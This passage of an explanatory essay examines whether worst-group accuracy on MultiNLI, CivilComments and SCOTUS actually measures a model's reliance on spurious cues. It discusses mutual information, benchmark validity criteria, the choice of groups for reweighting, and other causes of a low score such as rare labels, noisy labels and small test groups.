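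$$I = 1.585 - (0.071 \times 1.030 + 0.929 \times 1.581) \approx 0.043 \text{ bits}$$

Yang and colleagues list 0.03 for MultiNLI, the same quantity in natural-log units. The table gives the results for all three datasets, along with the gap between BERT-Base's average and worst-group accuracy in Gee and colleagues' experiment.

| Dataset | Uncertainty about the label (bits) | Information from the attribute (bits) | Share of the uncertainty | BERT-Base's gap (points) |
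|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1.585 | 0.043 | 2.7% | 18.5 |
| SCOTUS, by direction | 2.973 | 0.027 | 0.9% | 32.3 |
| CivilComments, four groups | 0.510 | 0.012 | 2.4% | 40.7 |

Averaged over all examples, the attribute tells us very little about the label in any of the benchmarks. But most MultiNLI hypotheses contain no negation word, and learning this about a hypothesis removes only 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the label. Learning that a hypothesis does contain one removes 0.55 bits. About 92% of the information therefore comes from the 7% of pairs whose hypothesis has a negation word.

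A negation word can be enough to make a model label a neutral pair a contradiction. In MultiNLI, there are 0.86 contradictions for every neutral pair among pairs without a negation word, and 5.6 among pairs with one. A model that treats the word as independent evidence would therefore multiply the odds of contradiction over neutral by 6.5, and would get a neutral pair wrong even if the rest of the pair favoured neutral by 4 to 1. Neutral pairs with a negation word are only 1% of the data, so a 30-point drop in accuracy on them would lower average accuracy by just 0.3 points.

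The correlation alone can't explain a 30-point gap. The same counts are compatible with a model that ignores the attribute and with one that always follows it. Even a model that follows it changes its answer only when the other evidence is weak. In CivilComments, mentioning an identity multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 2.3, so the mention changes the model's answer only for comments that were already borderline. In SCOTUS, the odds that a case concerns privacy differ between liberal and conservative decisions by a factor of only about 2.4. For a model to lose 30 points this way, about 30% of the group's texts would have to be almost undecidable without the cue, and we would then need to explain why they are so hard.

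A network might give the cue more weight than its training frequencies justify, but counting examples can't show that it does. The size of the gap also doesn't indicate the strength of the correlation, because the two run in exactly opposite orders in the table.

### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun began *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) by observing that the best method differs between benchmarks. In results published by Yang and colleagues, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

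When group labels are unavailable, worst-group accuracy on the two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, is also only weakly correlated, at about 0.09 across the 17 methods that Yang and colleagues list. LDAM, a method for rare labels, scored 35 points below standard training on CivilComments but only 1 point below it on MultiNLI. Noise probably explains part of this weak correlation, since most methods score within a few points of each other on MultiNLI.

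Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: standard training should produce unequal accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree about methods with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train one model the standard way and another with each example weighted inversely to its group's size. They then compare how well the two predict the labels in the worst test group:

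$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{worst}} \mid X^{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y^{\text{worst}} \mid X^{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

They take a high $K$ to mean that the spurious correlation makes the task harder. Unlike mutual information, $K$ depends on how easily a model can learn the cue. When they covered Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, $K$ fell, although the annotated correlation between background and bird was unchanged.

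The table shows some of their results. The middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
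| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

CivilComments meets all three criteria, and MultiNLI meets all but the third, convergent validity. Bell and colleagues say they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose it wasn't designed for, not the corpus itself.

The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than it looks. Bell and colleagues note that values of $K$ can't be compared between BERT and the image network they used, so they leave CivilComments out of a later analysis. But their test of convergent validity compares each benchmark with all the others that met the first two criteria, and most of those are image datasets. The verdicts on both text datasets therefore rest largely on comparisons that Bell and colleagues consider invalid.

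The negative $K$ is also ambiguous, because it could mean that reweighting failed rather than that the cue was harmless. Sagawa and colleagues had found that fixed inverse-size weights did worse than standard training on MultiNLI, while group DRO did much better. Bell and colleagues recomputed $K$ with group DRO and found a correlation of 0.97 with the original values, but that figure covers all their datasets, so MultiNLI could still be an exception. The learning rate may be another problem. They give 0.001 for these models, which is 100 times the default for BERT in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If they used it for BERT too, the text models may have trained badly, although changing the learning rate had little effect on $K$ across the datasets overall.

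The favourable verdict on CivilComments has a different weakness, because class imbalance alone could produce it. Weighting the four groups equally raises the toxic comments' share of the total weight from 11% to 50%, so the reweighted model should do better on toxic comments even if identity mentions play no role. $K$ measures the benefit of reweighting whatever its cause, so it can't distinguish class imbalance from reliance on identity mentions. The ERM failure criterion can't either, because a classifier that always answers "not toxic" ignores identity mentions and still has extremely unequal accuracy across groups.

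SCOTUS would probably fail the discriminative power criterion if we grouped decisions only by direction. In Chalkidis and colleagues' experiment, the worst-group scores of the methods other than adversarial removal have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points of macro-F1. With 22 groups, SCOTUS would easily meet the ERM failure criterion, but rare labels and tiny test groups could explain the low worst-group score.

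Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. This beat averaging over all benchmarks on most of the datasets they tried, but often by a point or less. They couldn't test this approach on CivilComments, where group DRO and resampling scored 72.53% and 72.50% in their runs. Yang and colleagues had found resampling ahead by 2.7 points, so even the ranking on a single benchmark isn't very stable.

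### Reweighting the wrong groups

A gap between groups doesn't show which groups to use in training. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of groups on CivilComments and three image datasets. For CivilComments, they grouped comments by whether they mentioned a religion and selected them so that toxicity went with the mention of gender in 95% of one group and 80% of the other. In the test set, all eight combinations of toxicity, gender and religion were equally common.

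Standard training reached 88.6% accuracy on validation data with the same mix as the training data, but only 72.6% on the balanced test set. On the validation data, accuracy differed by 9.5 points between the two religion groups and only 1.6 points between the two gender groups. Anyone looking at these gaps would have blamed religion, although the misleading cue was gender. (These groups pool toxic and harmless comments. Grouping by gender and label together should have revealed the problem, since a model that follows the cue fails on toxic comments without a gender mention and harmless comments with one.)

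Using the attribute with the visible gap for mitigation lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments, which covered four datasets and four methods, and made no difference in another 4. Grouping by the misleading cue and the label worked much better, and also reduced the gap between the groups defined by the other attribute.

The reason is clearest for resampling. Each combination of religion and label already makes up 25% of the training data, so sampling them equally changes nothing. For gender and label, the two combinations that follow the correlation each make up 43.75%, and the two that break it each make up 6.25%. Sampling these equally makes the comments that break the correlation four times as common.

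Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping can bring the training data to the balanced test distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting. (The paper writes the divergence in the opposite direction, but its numbers match this formula.) Grouping by religion and label leaves $D$ at its original 0.527. Grouping by gender and label lowers it to 0.113, and using all three variables lowers it to zero. Across groupings, this measure correlated strongly with performance on the balanced test set.

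Splitting groups more finely mattered less. On CivilComments, training with groups based on specific mentions, such as male or Christian, gave about the same results as training with groups based on any mention of gender or religion. The choice between four and sixteen groups may therefore affect the reported score more than what a model learns. Errors in the group annotations also did little harm until the error rate exceeded 10%.

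The experiment used a much stronger correlation than the one in the real CivilComments data, and the researchers knew what the cue was. The problem it revealed still applies to SCOTUS, where reweighting liberal and conservative decisions can't correct for a shortage of privacy cases.

### Other causes of a low score

The table lists the main explanations for a low worst-group score and how far each applies to the three datasets.

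| Possible cause | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS, 22 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the cue | Supported by edit-based tests | Supported by edit-based tests | Untested, and direction is a poor shortcut |
| Rare labels | No, the three labels are balanced | Yes, 11% of comments are toxic | Yes, two areas have under 100 training opinions each |
| Harder examples | Likely, especially contradiction against neutral | Likely, for heated arguments about identities | Possible, for opinions that raise several issues |
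| Noisy labels | Yes, most labels come from one writer | Yes, borderline comments depend on who rated them | Yes, coders must choose between overlapping issues |
| Tiny test groups | No, the smallest has 886 pairs | No, the smallest of four has 6,063 comments | Yes, the smallest has three opinions |

Label errors distort accuracy more in a small group when mislabelled examples from a large group end up in it. MultiNLI's test set has about 6,700 contradictions with a negation word and 1,148 neutral pairs with one. If 2% of those contradictions were mislabelled "neutral", these 134 or so pairs would make up 12% of the neutral group, and a model that judged every pair correctly would score only 88% there. This is a real possibility, because nobody rechecked most of these labels. Yang and colleagues say they didn't consider mislabelling.

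Difficulty is harder to measure, but each group's accuracy gives some idea of it. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) reports BERT's accuracy on all six MultiNLI groups. The first column below shows the results of ordinary training with the three labels sampled equally.

| Group | Labels sampled equally | Group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation word | 82.7 | 77.4 | −5.3 |
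| Contradiction, negation word | 95.5 | 93.5 | −2.0 |
| Entailment, no negation word | 79.4 | 82.5 | +3.1 |
| Entailment, negation word | 72.6 | 79.7 | +7.1 |
| Neutral, no negation word | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Neutral, negation word | 67.3 | 77.6 | +10.3 |

Group DRO raised accuracy most where a negation word suggests the wrong answer, as we would expect if it reduced reliance on the cue. But the accuracy advantage of contradictions with a negation word over other contradictions grew from 12.8 to 16.1 points. If that advantage came only from reliance on the cue, it should have shrunk. Contradictions with "nobody" or "never" may be easier to recognise. The model also seems to answer "contradiction" less often in general, which would raise accuracy on neutral pairs both with and without a negation word.

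(The same table in the paper gives group DRO's worst accuracy as 77.6%, although contradictions without a negation word scored 77.4%. The difference is trivial here, but it shows that the worst group can change after training.)

Difficulty can also differ between groups of the same size. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) compared pairs of demographic groups on the task of detecting whom a post is about. In one pair, results were better for the larger group, while in another, the groups were about the same size but one was harder to model. Collecting more data might close the first gap but do little for the second.

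### Why a group failure matters anyway

Defenders of worst-group accuracy can reply that a failure matters to the people affected, whatever caused it. Someone whose harmless comment about being Muslim is removed from a website has the same complaint whether the classifier reacted to the word "Muslim", had too few examples or learned from careless raters. Yang and colleagues note that when groups are demographic, maximising the worst group's performance is the same goal as minimax fairness, the standard of judging a system by how it treats the group it serves worst.

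This is a good reason to measure group accuracy, and it is strongest for CivilComments, though the groups there consist of comments that mention an identity, not comments by people who have it. In MultiNLI, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word don't correspond to any group of people, so the reason to measure accuracy on them has to be reliability. If such pairs become more common, a model that fails on them will make more mistakes, whatever the cause of the failures. For SCOTUS, a legal researcher who needs every privacy case has good reason to care if a classifier misses them, but the test set must contain enough privacy cases to show this.

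But the defence doesn't show that a low score measures reliance on a cue, and people who want to fix the failure do need to know its cause. Adding toxic examples may help with class imbalance but won't correct bad labels. Alloula and colleagues found that choosing the wrong groups can make a model worse.

Pfohl and colleagues show that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between populations. When the sample is biased, comparisons between subgroups may be invalid unless researchers state how the bias arose. This is a concern for CivilComments because Borkan and colleagues used a model to preselect some of the comments for identity annotation. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating causal assumptions and reweighting results to control for differences between the groups.

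Whether these benchmarks measure reliance on spurious cues depends largely on decisions researchers make before testing any model. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that such choices affect the results and the conclusions drawn from them, and that evaluators should document their reasons. For these three datasets, that would mean reporting which words or identities define the groups, how many test examples each group has, and the accuracy in every group instead of only the worst.
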